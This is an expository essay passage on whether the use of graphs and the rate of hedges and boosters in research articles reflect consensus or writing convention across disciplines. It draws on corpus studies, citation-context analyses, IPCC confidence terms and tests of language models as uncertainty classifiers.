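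Part of the tradition has weakened in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, the field's leading experimental journal. In *Beyond inference by eye* (2019), Kyonka, Mitchell and Bizo examined 240 of its articles, taking the first 40 empirical articles from every fifth year between 1992 and 2017. Two of those years had too few, so they added articles from the start of the following year. The proportion of articles with significance tests rose over the period, and 56 per cent of the whole sample reported one. If tests replace graphs, as the history of statistics suggests they might, graphs should have become rarer.

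Articles with statistical tests had about as many figures as articles without them. The averages were 6.4 and 6.1, a difference well within the range of chance. These totals include drawings of equipment and other figures without data. Articles with tests had about 5.8 data graphs each and articles without them about 5.1, calculated from the published counts. Figures that showed only group data were somewhat more likely to come from articles with tests, but the increase in testing did not reduce the share of articles that plotted individual subjects. Kyonka and colleagues conclude that in this journal tests supplement the older kinds of analysis. The same may not be true in mainstream psychology, where almost every article already reports a test and few researchers were trained in another way of judging results.

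The record also offers a rough check on whether software and easier drawing increase the number of graphs. Drawing a graph became much easier between 1992 and 2017. The average number of figures per article rose from 5.0 in 1992 to about 7 in 2012 and then fell to 6.0. But a figure in this journal may contain many panels, often one for each subject, which a count of figures misses. Multiplying the number of data figures by their average number of panels gives the following results.

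| Year | Data panels per article |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 26 |
| 1997 | 40 |
| 2002 | 28 |
| 2007 | 30 |
| 2012 | 31 |
| 2017 | 24 |

There is no lasting increase, so the labour of drawing does not seem to have kept authors from printing more graphs, at least in this journal. The data do not include page area, which could have changed if the panels became larger or smaller. Easier drawing might also have made more difference in a field that prints few graphs.

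Official guidance seems to have had little effect either. In 1999 a task force of the American Psychological Association advised researchers to graph their data and to show error bars where possible, and in 2001 the association put much of this advice into its publication manual. Authors in the journal used error bars more often over time, but the increase was gradual, with no jump around those years. Kyonka and colleagues attribute it to a general change in scientific practice. If convention explains the graphs in this journal, researchers probably learn it much more from one another than from written rules.

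Behaviour analysis is harder to reconcile with the persuasion thesis. Only 3 per cent of the articles had no figures, so if graphs bring about agreement, they should do so here. Yet Kyonka and colleagues cite studies going back to 1979 in which people often disagreed about how to interpret the same single-subject graphs. Agreement was generally higher among behaviour analysts with more training and recognised expertise. To agree, readers also needed to have learned a common way of reading the graphs.

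The graphs may also be poor at the tasks Latour had in mind. *A critical review of line graphs in behavior analytic journals* (2017) examined 4,313 line graphs from 11 journals and found that many departed from the standards for constructing and labelling graphs. A reader can't easily lay one curve over another if the axes differ or lack clear labels. Behaviour analysts might agree more if they drew better graphs, as a defender of Latour could argue, but that would mean the amount of space given to graphs is a poor guide to how well they persuade.

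### How the explanations fit together

Persuasion is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Experiments give little sign that graphs make readers believe a text, and behaviour analysts use graphs heavily but still don't agree on how to read them. Graphs may still help to settle disputes between specialists, but nothing here suggests that this effect is large enough to explain the differences between whole fields in the survey results.

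Both of the other explanations are partly right. Large, regular effects make graphs more useful, which is probably a major reason why physicists print more of them than sociologists do. But this does not explain why a field keeps its way of presenting results when its researchers could show the same data differently. Convention explains that better, and it also accounts for rapid changes in the types of graph that authors use. But convention alone would leave the order of the fields to chance, with no reason for physics, chemistry and biology all to have settled on graphs while the social sciences did not.

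The explanations can all be true at once. The founders of a specialty might plot their results because the effects are striking and they want to convince sceptical colleagues. Their students would then learn that a proper paper has graphs, and might keep drawing them after the specialty moved on to weaker effects. The students might also choose problems and methods whose results suit plotting, as behaviour analysts seem to do. A single survey of such a specialty could not separate the explanations, because all three would predict a high graph area. Researchers would have to follow the specialty over time, or compare papers with strong and weak effects in the same journal.

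Even if convention partly explains why some fields print more graphs, graph area could still reflect consensus, because a shared convention is a modest form of agreement on methods. When 97 per cent of the articles in a journal contain figures, its authors evidently agree on how to present a result. But researchers can agree just as firmly on tables. If every sociologist accepted the same form of regression table, sociology would have a strong consensus on presentation and a graph area close to zero.

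## Hedges and boosters, and how often each discipline uses them

Caution is harder to measure than the area of a graph, because the same word may express it in one sentence and not in the next. Linguists usually estimate it by counting hedges and boosters. A hedge is a word or phrase that withholds full commitment to a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "suggests". A booster is one that expresses certainty, such as "clearly", "prove" or "of course". "Rainfall may explain the loss" contains a hedge, and "Rainfall clearly explains the loss" contains a booster. "Rainfall explains the loss" contains neither, although it sounds at least as certain as the version with "clearly".

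### What hedges and boosters are for

Many recent counts use categories from the applied linguist Ken Hyland. His *Disciplines and Discourses* defines hedges as devices that let an author present information as opinion rather than fact. His 1998 book on research articles gives a fuller account, in which hedges can help state a claim accurately, protect the writer, or leave room for the reader to disagree.

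The most familiar purpose of hedging is accuracy. Hyland quotes biologists who offer three possible reasons why air bubbles disappear from a plant's water vessels after the plant freezes and thaws. They write that rising pressure "may" force the bubbles back into solution and that water "could" refill the vessels. Without the hedges, they would be claiming to know which process was at work.

A hedge protects the writer if a claim turns out to be wrong or attracts criticism. In *Disciplinary and Paradigmatic Influences on Interactional Metadiscourse in Research Articles*, Hu and Cao (2015) found that social scientists hedge when they discuss the limitations of their own studies, which lets them answer critics in advance. A biologist told Hyland that colleagues don't encourage people to "nail their colours to the mast", because a journal might then reject the paper.

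Authors hedge partly out of courtesy, to leave readers room to disagree. Hu and Cao found that authors also hedge their recommendations for practice and further research, since telling colleagues what to do can seem presumptuous. An author who is certain that a rival's theory fails might write only that it "may be incomplete".

Only one of the three purposes, accuracy, is plainly about uncertainty. A single "may" can serve all three, and a reader usually can't tell which one the author had in mind. A field's hedge rate therefore reflects tact and self-protection as well as doubt about the facts. Authors who face harsh referees might hedge more than authors in other fields, even when their evidence is at least as good.

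Boosters are just as mixed a sign of certainty. Writing "of course" implies that readers already agree, which makes it awkward for them to object. A sociologist told Hyland about trying to sound strong and committed "even when I'm uncertain". In that case the writer uses a booster to counter expected resistance, so it isn't a sign of settled knowledge.

### From a word list to a rate

A typical count has four steps.

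1. Draw up a list of words and phrases that often work as hedges.
2. Search the articles for every instance of them.
3. Read each instance in its sentence, and discard those that do not hedge a claim.
4. Divide the number that remain by the number of words in the articles, and multiply by 1,000.

Consider an invented sentence of 20 words: "In May we could not reach the site, but later data suggest that rainfall may explain the loss of seedlings." A search for "may", "could" and "suggest" finds four instances, which gives a rate of 4 ÷ 20 × 1,000 = 200 per 1,000 words. But the first "May" is a month, and "could" describes what the researchers were able to do in the past. Only "suggest" and the second "may" are hedges, so the correct rate is 100. The bare list has doubled it. (Both rates are far above normal, because the sentence is so short. Hyland found an average of 14.5 hedges per 1,000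 words, or about one every 69 words.)

A case-sensitive search would exclude the month of May, but it would also miss "Perhaps" at the start of a sentence. Other errors are harder to fix because the same word can have several functions. Hu and Cao note that "should" is a hedge in "the first position should show no difference", expresses an attitude in "facilitators should intervene", and instructs the reader in "it should be noted". The booster "show" expresses certainty when a study shows that an assumption is wrong, but not when a figure shows the flow of participants through a trial.

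False hits can distort a comparison even when they are equally common in every field. Suppose authors in one field hedge 18 times per 1,000 words and authors in another hedge 10 times. If counting with a bare list adds 10 false hits per 1,000 words to both, the rates become 28 and 20. The first field's rate then appears to be 1.4 times the second's, when the true ratio is 1.8. The distortion is worse if the false hits come mainly from one field, as they might if its authors write long accounts of what they could and could not measure.

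A list also misses uncertainty that authors express in other ways. "Nobody has repeated this experiment" contains no hedge, yet gives a good reason for doubt. Hyland points out that an author can even show caution by not drawing an obvious conclusion, which a word search can't detect.

Reading each instance in context removes many of the false hits but relies on human judgement. Hu and Cao had two people independently code nine of their articles and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was .97 for hedges but only .71 for boosters, so differences between fields are somewhat less certain for boosters than for hedges.

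### Patterns and language models

*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes UnScientify, a program that examines how words fit together instead of looking for them one at a time. It compares each sentence with up to 89 patterns of vocabulary and grammar, then checks whether the rest of the sentence cancels the uncertainty, as in a statement that the results confirm a hypothesis. Finally, it determines whether the uncertainty is the writers' own or that of earlier researchers they cite. A simple word count would miss that difference and could wrongly label a historian unsure for reporting that earlier scholars were.

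The program looks for uncertain sentences, which Ningrum and colleagues define as those that explicitly express missing knowledge, insufficient knowledge or a lack of precision. This definition excludes some hedges, such as a "may" that is only polite, and includes phrases that aren't hedges, such as "remains unexplained".

The researchers tested the program on 975 sentences from 312 articles in medicine, biology, social science and interdisciplinary journals. Two people had labelled the sentences by hand and judged 434 of them to be uncertain. The researchers had found 880 of the sentences by searching for words on published lists of uncertainty cues. At most 49 per cent of those 880 expressed uncertainty as the researchers defined it, so treating every sentence with a listed cue as uncertain would have mislabelled at least half of them.

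UnScientify labelled 80.8 per cent of the sentences correctly. It found about 415 of the 434 uncertain sentences, but also flagged about 168 of the 541 others. Despite its accuracy, it would therefore have put the share of uncertain sentences at 60 per cent, a third higher than the human annotators' 45 per cent. The uncertain sentences it missed mostly used phrasings that its patterns did not cover, such as saying that a study needs to be replicated with a larger sample.

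Researchers can also ask a language model whether a sentence expresses uncertainty. Ningrum and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, using three wordings of the prompt and two randomness settings. The best combination was right 73.8 per cent of the time. When they ran it three times on the same 975 sentences, the answers were inconsistent for 98 of them. RoBERTa, a smaller and older model that they trained on the labelled sentences, reached 79.9 per cent.

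GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well do better. With at least one prompt, UnScientify's lead over GPT-4 was not statistically significant. The more lasting difference is that a researcher who disagrees with a result from UnScientify can find the pattern that produced it and change that pattern, whereas a language model's results can't be traced in a comparable way.

### Eight disciplines in Hyland's corpus

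Hyland compared 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines, totalling about 1.4 million words. Researchers in each discipline named its leading journals, and he chose articles at random from current issues. He searched for 320 words and phrases that might mark hedges, boosters or other ways of addressing the reader. He examined every instance in context, and a colleague independently checked a sample.

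| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Hedges for each booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

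Authors in all four soft disciplines hedged more than authors in any of the hard ones, although sociologists hedged only slightly more than biologists. The division is less clear for boosters, because physicists used more of them than sociologists did.

Hyland writes that the soft disciplines use about two and a half times as many hedges and boosters as the hard ones. The rates in his table give a ratio of about 1.7. Counts per article give a ratio of about 3 because the soft articles were nearly twice as long, averaging about 7,200 words compared with 3,900 for the hard articles. Comparisons of fields should therefore use rates, since counts per article partly reflect article length.

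He explains that authors in a hard field can leave a good deal unsaid because their readers know the earlier work and can judge whether the authors have applied the methods properly. Scientists in these fields often work for years on the same few problems, with expensive equipment at a small number of sites. In the soft fields, researchers have less control over variables, get more varied results and have fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim. They hedge because readers might reasonably interpret the evidence differently, and they use boosters to defend their own interpretation against the alternatives.

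Hard scientists also avoid hedges and boosters because these remind readers that a person is making a judgement, and many scientists prefer their conclusions to seem to come directly from the results. When they do hedge, they tend to write that noise "may have caused" a deviation, whereas sociologists are more likely to write "I think". A physicist told Hyland that tying decisions about the findings closely to the results is more convincing.

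This explanation fits the rates, but it combines several causes. Limited control over variables reflects the subject's complexity, agreed grounds for accepting claims reflect consensus, and keeping the author out of sight is a convention. The interviews show that researchers are aware of the convention, but they can't show how much of the difference in rates it explains.

### Comparisons that fit less well

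In 2025, Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra repeated the comparison in *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, using about 1.6 million words from articles published between 2016 and 2020. The articles came from leading journals in four hard disciplines (chemistry, engineering, mathematics and physics) and four soft ones (business, history, linguistics and political science). Trained assistants searched them for a list of expressions and removed irrelevant instances.

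In Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's appendix, the soft disciplines have 9.5 hedges per 1,000 words and the hard ones 8.4. The difference is statistically significant, but at 13 per cent it is much smaller than the one Hyland found. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra also contradict these figures in their main text, where they write that hedges are more frequent in the hard sciences. Although the soft disciplines hedged more overall, historians (7.1) hedged less than physicists (9.8), mathematicians (9.2) and engineers (8.3). Chemists hedged least (6.2) and political scientists most (10.7).

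The figure for physics is close to Hyland's 9.6. The two surveys disagree much more about the soft fields. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra found 9.5 hedges per 1,000 words in linguistics, while Hyland found 18.0 in applied linguistics. The different specialties, or changes in writing habits since Hyland collected his articles, may explain part of the difference. The word lists probably matter too. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra counted "can", "especially", "particularly" and "simply" as hedges. Their list also includes "assume" and "suppose", which mathematicians use to set up a proof. "Suppose that x is even" doesn't express doubt about x, and if the assistants kept such instances, mathematicians would look more cautious than they are.

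Their booster figures are not usable. The appendix gives a combined rate of 1.7 per 100,000 words for the four hard disciplines, which is impossible because none of them has a rate below 5.1. The rates are also implausibly low for a list that includes words as common as "show" and "will". The highest, 15.6 per 100,000 words in linguistics, is about a twentieth of the lowest in Hyland's corpus.

Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra also asked which features best predict whether an article is hard or soft. They started with nine kinds of expression and removed those that added little to the prediction, including both hedges and boosters. The five that remained were adverbs such as "perhaps" and "certainly", words that express an attitude, and clauses that depend on certain adjectives, nouns and verbs. Using only these five, a program sorted the eight disciplines into two groups that exactly matched the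 hard and soft ones.

Caution may still be relevant to the distinction between hard and soft disciplines. Adverbs such as "perhaps", "possibly" and "probably" appeared in two of the nine categories, adverbs of likelihood and hedges. When two categories share words, the model may drop one because the other already provides the same information. Adverbs of likelihood were more than twice as common in the soft disciplines as in the hard ones, at 56 per 100,000 words against 25, while "can", "could", "may" and "might" were about equally common in both. So fields may differ more in which hedges they use than in how many, and a single total can hide that.

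Hu and Cao found no difference in hedging between three social sciences, but a large one between research methods. They hand-coded everything after the methods section in 120 articles, 40 each from applied linguistics, education and psychology. Applied linguists used 9.3 hedges per 1,000 words, psychologists 9.1 and education researchers 8.6. People usually consider psychology the hardest of the three, so if hedging followed hardness closely, psychologists should have hedged least.

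Half the articles in each discipline reported quantitative research, and half reported qualitative research such as interviews and observation. The quantitative articles had 11.6 hedges per 1,000 words, 1.8 times the rate of 6.5 in the qualitative ones. The difference between Hyland's soft and hard fields was about as large, but there the soft fields hedged more.

Hu and Cao explain this by what each kind of researcher tries to establish. Quantitative researchers who find a statistical relation between two variables can only infer that one causes the other, so they have to allow for other explanations. A qualitative researcher who interviews a teacher about why she changed her lessons can report the teacher's own explanation. That researcher may still be wrong, but feels less need to qualify the claim. If Hu and Cao are right, hedging depends partly on the kind of claim a method leads researchers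 to make. Papers in a field that moved from interviews to surveys and statistical tests might then contain more hedges, even as the field came to look harder to outsiders.

Hedge rates also varied widely among articles in the same discipline. Each discipline averaged about 9 hedges per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. An article with 13 hedges per 1,000 words would not be unusual in any of the three disciplines, so one paper's rate is weak evidence of which field it comes from.

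The pattern can also change with the type of text. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra describe two studies of short presentations by doctoral students, in which students in the hard sciences marked their own stance more often than students in other fields. In one of the studies, they did so mostly with hedges and boosters. According to Hyland, scientists can leave much unsaid in their articles because their readers share their background. A student explaining a laboratory result to a general audience can't rely on that shared background.

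Different fields can use the same words differently. In a study of Slovenian doctoral theses, social scientists and humanities scholars more often used adverbs like "possibly" and "probably" to express doubt about their own analyses, while natural scientists more often used them to describe the things they studied. For example, a chemist who writes that a molecule will probably break apart within an hour may be sure of that probability.

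### How a language model rates the strength of claims

Researchers can also assess how strongly an article claims its main result, instead of counting words. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI language model that researchers can run on their own computers, to make this assessment. He wanted to know whether a model given only papers' abstracts would become overconfident about their findings.

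He chose eight journals from MDPI, a large publisher that provides the full text of all its articles in a convenient form, and took up to 5,000 articles from each. The journals cover agronomy, electronics, healthcare, the humanities, molecular chemistry, the social sciences, sustainability and fractional calculus, a branch of mathematics. He had the model read the full text of each article and record whether it used hedges when reporting or discussing its results, whether it used boosters there, and how strong its overall claim was on a scale from 1 to 10.

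Claims were strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. In most of the journals, the model detected hedges in almost every article. Fewer articles contained them in *Fractal and Fractional*, the mathematical journal, and in *Electronics*, perhaps because authors have no reason to hedge a proof. No journal had boosters in nearly all of its articles, and boosters were more common where hedges were rarer. Thelwall suggests that claims about people may be weaker because human behaviour varies so much. This explanation relies on the complexity of the subject and does not require researchers to disagree.

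In a second test, the model identified each article's main result and rated how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Only 14,149 of the 34,073 articles in the sample received all three ratings, because many lacked one of these sections. The three ratings were similar in the humanities and social science journals. In the other six journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. They were strongest in the conclusions in some journals and in the abstract in others, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. Most of these differences were larger than chance would explain.

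Anyone comparing hedge counts across disciplines has to use the same parts of articles. A survey that used abstracts for chemistry and full texts for sociology would exaggerate the difference between the two fields, because it would leave out the section where chemists hedge most.

The study covered only eight journals, too few to represent all research, and all from one publisher whose journals often cover interdisciplinary topics. The humanities journal supplied only 193 articles to the second test, 16 per cent of its sample. Thelwall used a single model, and another might have rated the same articles differently.

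Thelwall also did not compare the model's ratings with human judgements. He didn't need to, because he was asking how a language model interprets the text, but the omission matters much more when the ratings are used to compare fields. He notes that a model may judge certainty partly from an article's topic as well as from its wording. GPT-OSS 120B has presumably learned from its training data that people regard mathematics as certain and the study of society as open to dispute. If it gave a mathematics paper a 9 partly because of its subject, the ranking would reflect the fields' reputations, much as the psychologists' ratings of hardness did in the graph surveys.

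This objection is weaker for the comparison of sections, since the abstract and the discussion of one article share the same topic. The model might still rate a passage as bolder because it is in an abstract, or as more cautious because it is in a discussion. A researcher could test this by moving some passages from the discussion into the abstract and rating them again with the model. Replacing an article's technical terms with invented ones could test the influence of topic.

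### Why boosters can increase with hedges

Hyland and Thelwall seem to disagree about how boosters relate to hedges. In Hyland's corpus, the disciplines that hedge more also tend to use more boosters, though the correlation across his eight disciplines is .66, just short of the .71 needed for significance with so few points. In Thelwall's journals, boosters were more common where hedges were rarer. The conflict is most direct in electronics, since electronic engineers have the lowest booster rate in Hyland's table. *Electronics* is one of the two journals in which Thelwall's model found fewer articles with hedges, and if it follows his general pattern, more of its articles have boosters.

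Some of the conflict comes from what each of them recorded. Hyland measured how often the words occur, and Thelwall's model gave one yes or no for a whole article. If hedges were scattered at random through the text, the share of articles with at least one would be

share = 1 − e^(−m)

where m is the average number per article. When m is 3, the share is already 95 per cent. Mechanical engineers hedged least in Hyland's corpus, but their articles still had about 31 hedges each, and marketing articles had about 143. A yes-or-no question would put both disciplines at practically 100 per cent and miss the whole difference between them.

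By the same reasoning, nearly every article in Hyland's corpus should contain a booster, because even the electronic engineers used 11 or 12 per article. Thelwall's model found boosters in a much smaller share of articles. It must have applied a stricter standard, perhaps because the prompt gave only "clearly" and "prove" as examples and covered only the results. Hyland's booster rate would then include many mild expressions of certainty that Thelwall's measure leaves out.

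The choice of fields matters too. Thelwall's pattern depends heavily on two journals with a lot of formal mathematics, and Hyland's corpus has no mathematics journals. In a mathematical paper, "we prove that" describes what the authors are doing and also expresses certainty. Without those two journals, the number of articles containing hedges would differ little among the remaining six, so there would be little variation in hedging for booster use to correlate with.

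Thelwall suggests that some authors use boosters in place of hedges. The journal averages do not establish this, just as a correlation between fields may not hold among single articles. Half the papers in *Electronics* could contain both hedges and boosters, and the other half neither. He would need to check whether the articles without hedges are the ones that contain boosters.

Neither Hyland nor Hu and Cao found that fewer hedges went with more boosters, as would happen if the two were opposite ends of one scale. The following table uses Hyland's rates, weighted by the number of words in each discipline, and Hu and Cao's averages for the two kinds of research.

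| Articles | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Boosters as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland's soft disciplines | 17.8 | 7.0 | 28% |
| Hyland's hard disciplines | 10.5 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Quantitative social science | 11.6 | 3.3 | 22% |
| Qualitative social science | 6.5 | 1.9 | 22% |

In both comparisons, one group of authors uses hedges and boosters much more often than the other, but in nearly the same ratio. Both rates can rise together because authors often apply hedges and boosters to different claims. Hu and Cao found that quantitative researchers tend to attach boosters to specific statistical results and hedges to the explanation of those results. For example, an author might write that a test clearly showed a difference between two groups, and then that the difference may be due to age. An article with more results to report and explain will contain more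 of both.

A single phrase can contain both hedges and boosters. One of Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's examples, from an article on international disputes under American presidents from the South, begins "It seems fairly certain". The hedges "seems" and "fairly" weaken the booster "certain".

A single scale also leaves out plain statements. "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" has no booster, because readers are unlikely to dispute it. A field whose members agree on a lot might use few hedges and few boosters, yet still make very strong claims. Thelwall's rating of claim strength could in principle detect these claims, which a count of boosters would miss.

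Subtracting boosters from hedges to get one score for caution would therefore be a mistake. With Hyland's rates, biology would score 9.7, philosophy 8.8 and sociology 9.6. Biologists would appear more tentative than philosophers and about as tentative as sociologists, even though they use fewer hedges than either.

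## Whether hedging follows agreement or writing convention

Counting hedges measures only how certain authors sound, which Thelwall calls linguistic certainty. He distinguishes this from epistemic certainty, which is how well the evidence supports a claim, and social certainty, which is how widely other researchers accept it. An author can write "may" about a claim that everyone accepts, or omit it from a claim that almost nobody accepts.

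The consensus reading is that authors hedge a claim less as their colleagues come to accept it. If so, a field with many accepted claims should have a low hedge rate. The convention reading is that hedging depends on the type of text, the author's training and what editors expect. If so, hedge rates could fall while researchers disagreed as much as before, or stay level while they settled a long dispute.

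The differences Hyland found between disciplines could reflect either agreement or convention, because disciplines differ in both. More useful evidence comes from cases where one changes and the other probably doesn't.

### Hedges in the sentences that cite a paper

When authors cite an earlier paper, they often restate its claim and show how far they trust it. Together, many such sentences give a rough picture of how a paper's readers regard it. *Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (Small, 2018) used this idea to study the 1,000 most cited papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citations, reports that the study covered 646,347 citing sentences.

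About 55 per cent of the 1,000 were method papers, which other researchers cite mainly for a technique. Authors seldom hedged when they cited these. The word "may" appeared in roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the sentences citing method papers, and in 3.5 to 4.5 per cent of those citing other papers. Classifying the papers by the frequency of "may" alone was 83 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for calling every paper a method paper.

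The sentence "we measured the protein using Smith's assay" makes no claim about the assay that an author could hedge. On the consensus reading, authors don't hedge when they mention a technique because they all accept it, but a biologist who distrusts the assay and has no alternative might write the same sentence. The word "using" was in fact the best single predictor of a method paper, with 89.5 per cent accuracy.

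Small also measured consensus directly from the citing sentences, by calculating how similar each one was in wording to all the sentences citing the same paper. Method papers scored higher on this measure too. A high score shows that authors describe a paper in similar wording, which is a limited kind of agreement because they might describe a notorious mistake that way too.

Small and his colleagues later extended the work to just over a million papers, each with at least ten citing sentences. They calculated the share of those sentences that contained "may", "could" or "might".

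| Citing sentences | Hedged, non-method papers | Hedged, method papers |
|---|---|---|
| For the least cited papers | almost 9% | 5.5% |
| For the most cited papers | 5% | 1% |
| In the year of publication | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Twenty years after publication | 6.9% | 2.8% |

The hedge rate was about 2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in the number of citing sentences, or about 0.6 points (2 × log₁₀ 2) lower for each doubling. The pattern is clear across a million papers but useless for judging one paper. If each citing sentence has a 9 per cent chance of containing a hedge, a paper with ten citing sentences has a 39 per cent chance (0.91¹⁰) of having no hedged ones.

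The change with age is the stronger evidence for the consensus reading because it follows papers after publication. Among non-method papers published in 2000, the hedge rate fell from 12.3 per cent that year to 7.8 per cent after 17 years. The fall was generally steepest in the first five years, when one would expect colleagues to be testing and judging a new claim.

Some of the fall could occur because authors stop citing certain papers. Suppose half of the papers published in a year make claims that hold up, and authors hedge 6 per cent of the sentences citing them. The other half make doubtful claims, and authors hedge 14 per cent of the sentences citing those. If both halves are cited equally often at first, the overall rate is 10 per cent. Once authors stop citing the doubtful papers, the rate falls to 6 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about any claim. The fall would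 still reflect the field's judgement, because researchers would have dropped the doubtful claims.

A hedge in a citing sentence may also apply to something other than the cited claim. An author who writes that her result "may differ" from an earlier one because she used older mice is hedging her explanation of the difference. Mercer reports in *Hedging in Scientific Articles* that hedges are more frequent around citations, so these percentages cannot be compared with hedge rates for whole articles.

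Hedging in citations of one paper on cancer stem cells rose over time, while the average fell. Authors hedged 5 per cent of the sentences that cited it four years after publication and 15 per cent of those that cited it after ten years. By then, researchers had raised new questions about the clinical use of its findings. This is only one example, but the consensus reading predicts such an increase when a claim comes into doubt. Because the figures track a single paper, the increase can't be due to doubtful papers dropping out of the sample.

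### A vocabulary tied to agreement by rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a rule for when to hedge, which most research writing lacks. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set it out in a 2010 guidance note for the IPCC's report writers. A team that wants to state a finding proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency.
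2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. Combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low through low, medium and high to very high.
4. If the team can also estimate a probability, express it with a fixed term. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent.

Suppose many studies using different methods find that heat has reduced maize yields in a region. The evidence is robust and agreement is high, so the team can state the finding with high or very high confidence. If there were only three small studies, all with the same result, agreement would still be high but the evidence would be limited, and the team would have to choose a lower level. The rule requires confidence to rise with both evidence and agreement, but the team judges which level fits a given combination. When the evidence is overwhelming,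 authors may state the finding as fact.

The IPCC's statements on the causes of global warming show how such terms can change over time. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century, and in 2021 it called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the climate. The claim changed somewhat between reports, but the stated confidence rose each time.

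Hedging reflects consensus in these reports because their authors agreed to use it that way. This is poor evidence about ordinary articles, where a climate scientist can write "may" for any of the reasons that Hyland's biologists gave. Even in the reports, the link to consensus is weaker than it seems, because "agreement" can mean agreement among experts or among lines of evidence, and the probability terms have no direct link to agreement.

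A standard hedge count would also be a misleading measure of certainty in the reports. "Likely" is on most lists of hedges, so a finding that moved from "unlikely" to "very likely" would contain a hedge both times, while a finding stated with "low confidence" might contain none.

### Falling hedge rates since 1960

Yao and colleagues (2023) used a computer program to count about 50 hedging terms in 2,652 articles that the journal *Science* published between 1997 and 2021. The rate fell 42 per cent, from about 11.6 to 6.7 per 1,000 words. They read this decline as a sign that scientists increasingly write to promote their work.

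Growing agreement among researchers does not easily explain such a large fall in hedging. *Science* publishes new results from many fields, and its articles were as close to the research frontier in 2021 as in 1997. Researchers across all those fields would have to have come to agree much more about their newest findings within 25 years. A change in style is more plausible, although the journal's mix of subjects and the length of its articles may also have changed.

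Abstracts show the same trend over a longer period. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, reports that almost one in every 100 words in abstracts was a hedge in the 1950s, and that this frequency has since nearly halved.

Style could have changed for reasons other than promotion. Authors who wanted to sell their results would probably add boosters as they removed hedges. In *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, Yang and Guo (2025) counted both hedges and boosters in 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020, about 1.3 million words in all. For each year, they took four articles from each of five leading journals in each of four disciplines. They searched for over 200 expressions and checked every instance in context. The table gives their hedge rates, converted to hedges per 1,000 words.

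| Discipline | 1960 | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 14.4 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| History | 13.3 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Mechanical engineering | 12.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Physics | 11.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

Hedging fell by 36 to 40 per cent in every discipline. Between 1960 and 2020, boosters also fell in education, from 6.9 to 4.4 per 1,000 words, and in history, from 9.0 to 5.9, but changed little in the other two disciplines. Authors in education and history seem to have moved towards plain statements that show less of their own judgement of the evidence. Yang and Guo attribute this partly to the influence of the natural sciences on academic publishing.

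Each figure in the table is an average of only 20 articles. If the articles vary as much as Hu and Cao's did, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 hedges per 1,000 words, each average has a standard error of 1.0 (4.5 ÷ √20), and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4. The falls since 1960 are all at least 4.7, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in physics after 1990 is only 0.8 and may be due to chance.

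If hedge rates measured consensus, historians in 2020 would have agreed with one another about as much as mechanical engineers did in 1990, and nothing in the development of history as a discipline makes that believable. Comparisons within the same year are also unstable, though someone might defend the consensus reading by arguing that only those are meaningful. The two soft disciplines hedged 1.13 times as much as the two hard ones in 1960, 1.47 times in 1990 and 1.16 times in 2020.

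This may help explain why Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra found a much smaller gap in hedging between soft and hard disciplines in recent articles than Hyland did in his count, published in 2000. The hard disciplines had reduced their hedging by about a third between 1960 and 1990, and the soft ones reduced theirs later, between the two counts. If the gap measured relative consensus, historians and education researchers would have fallen behind the hard disciplines in agreement for thirty years and then caught up.

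Other counts over time show similar trends in the soft disciplines but mixed trends in the hard ones. Yang and Guo report that Hyland and Jiang, studying articles from 1965 to 2015, found that hedges and boosters declined in applied linguistics and sociology but hedges became more common in biology and electrical engineering. A count of doctoral dissertations also found that hedging increased in the sciences over time, but a count of biochemistry articles from 1972 to 2017 found less hedging and more boosters. Trends may differ between specialties and genres, or the results may depend on which words each study counted.

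The general decline in hedging complicates Small's results, because his team followed papers from 2000 over 17 years in which authors were hedging less anyway. If hedging in *Science* declined at a constant percentage rate, the fall would be about 32 per cent over 17 years. The hedge rate in sentences citing the papers from 2000 fell by 37 per cent, so a change in style throughout biomedicine could account for most of that fall. Small's choice of which words to count makes the problem worse, because Yang and Guo found that authors were using fewer modal verbs such as "may" and "could" but slightly more verbs such as "suggest" and "indicate", which Small's team did not count.

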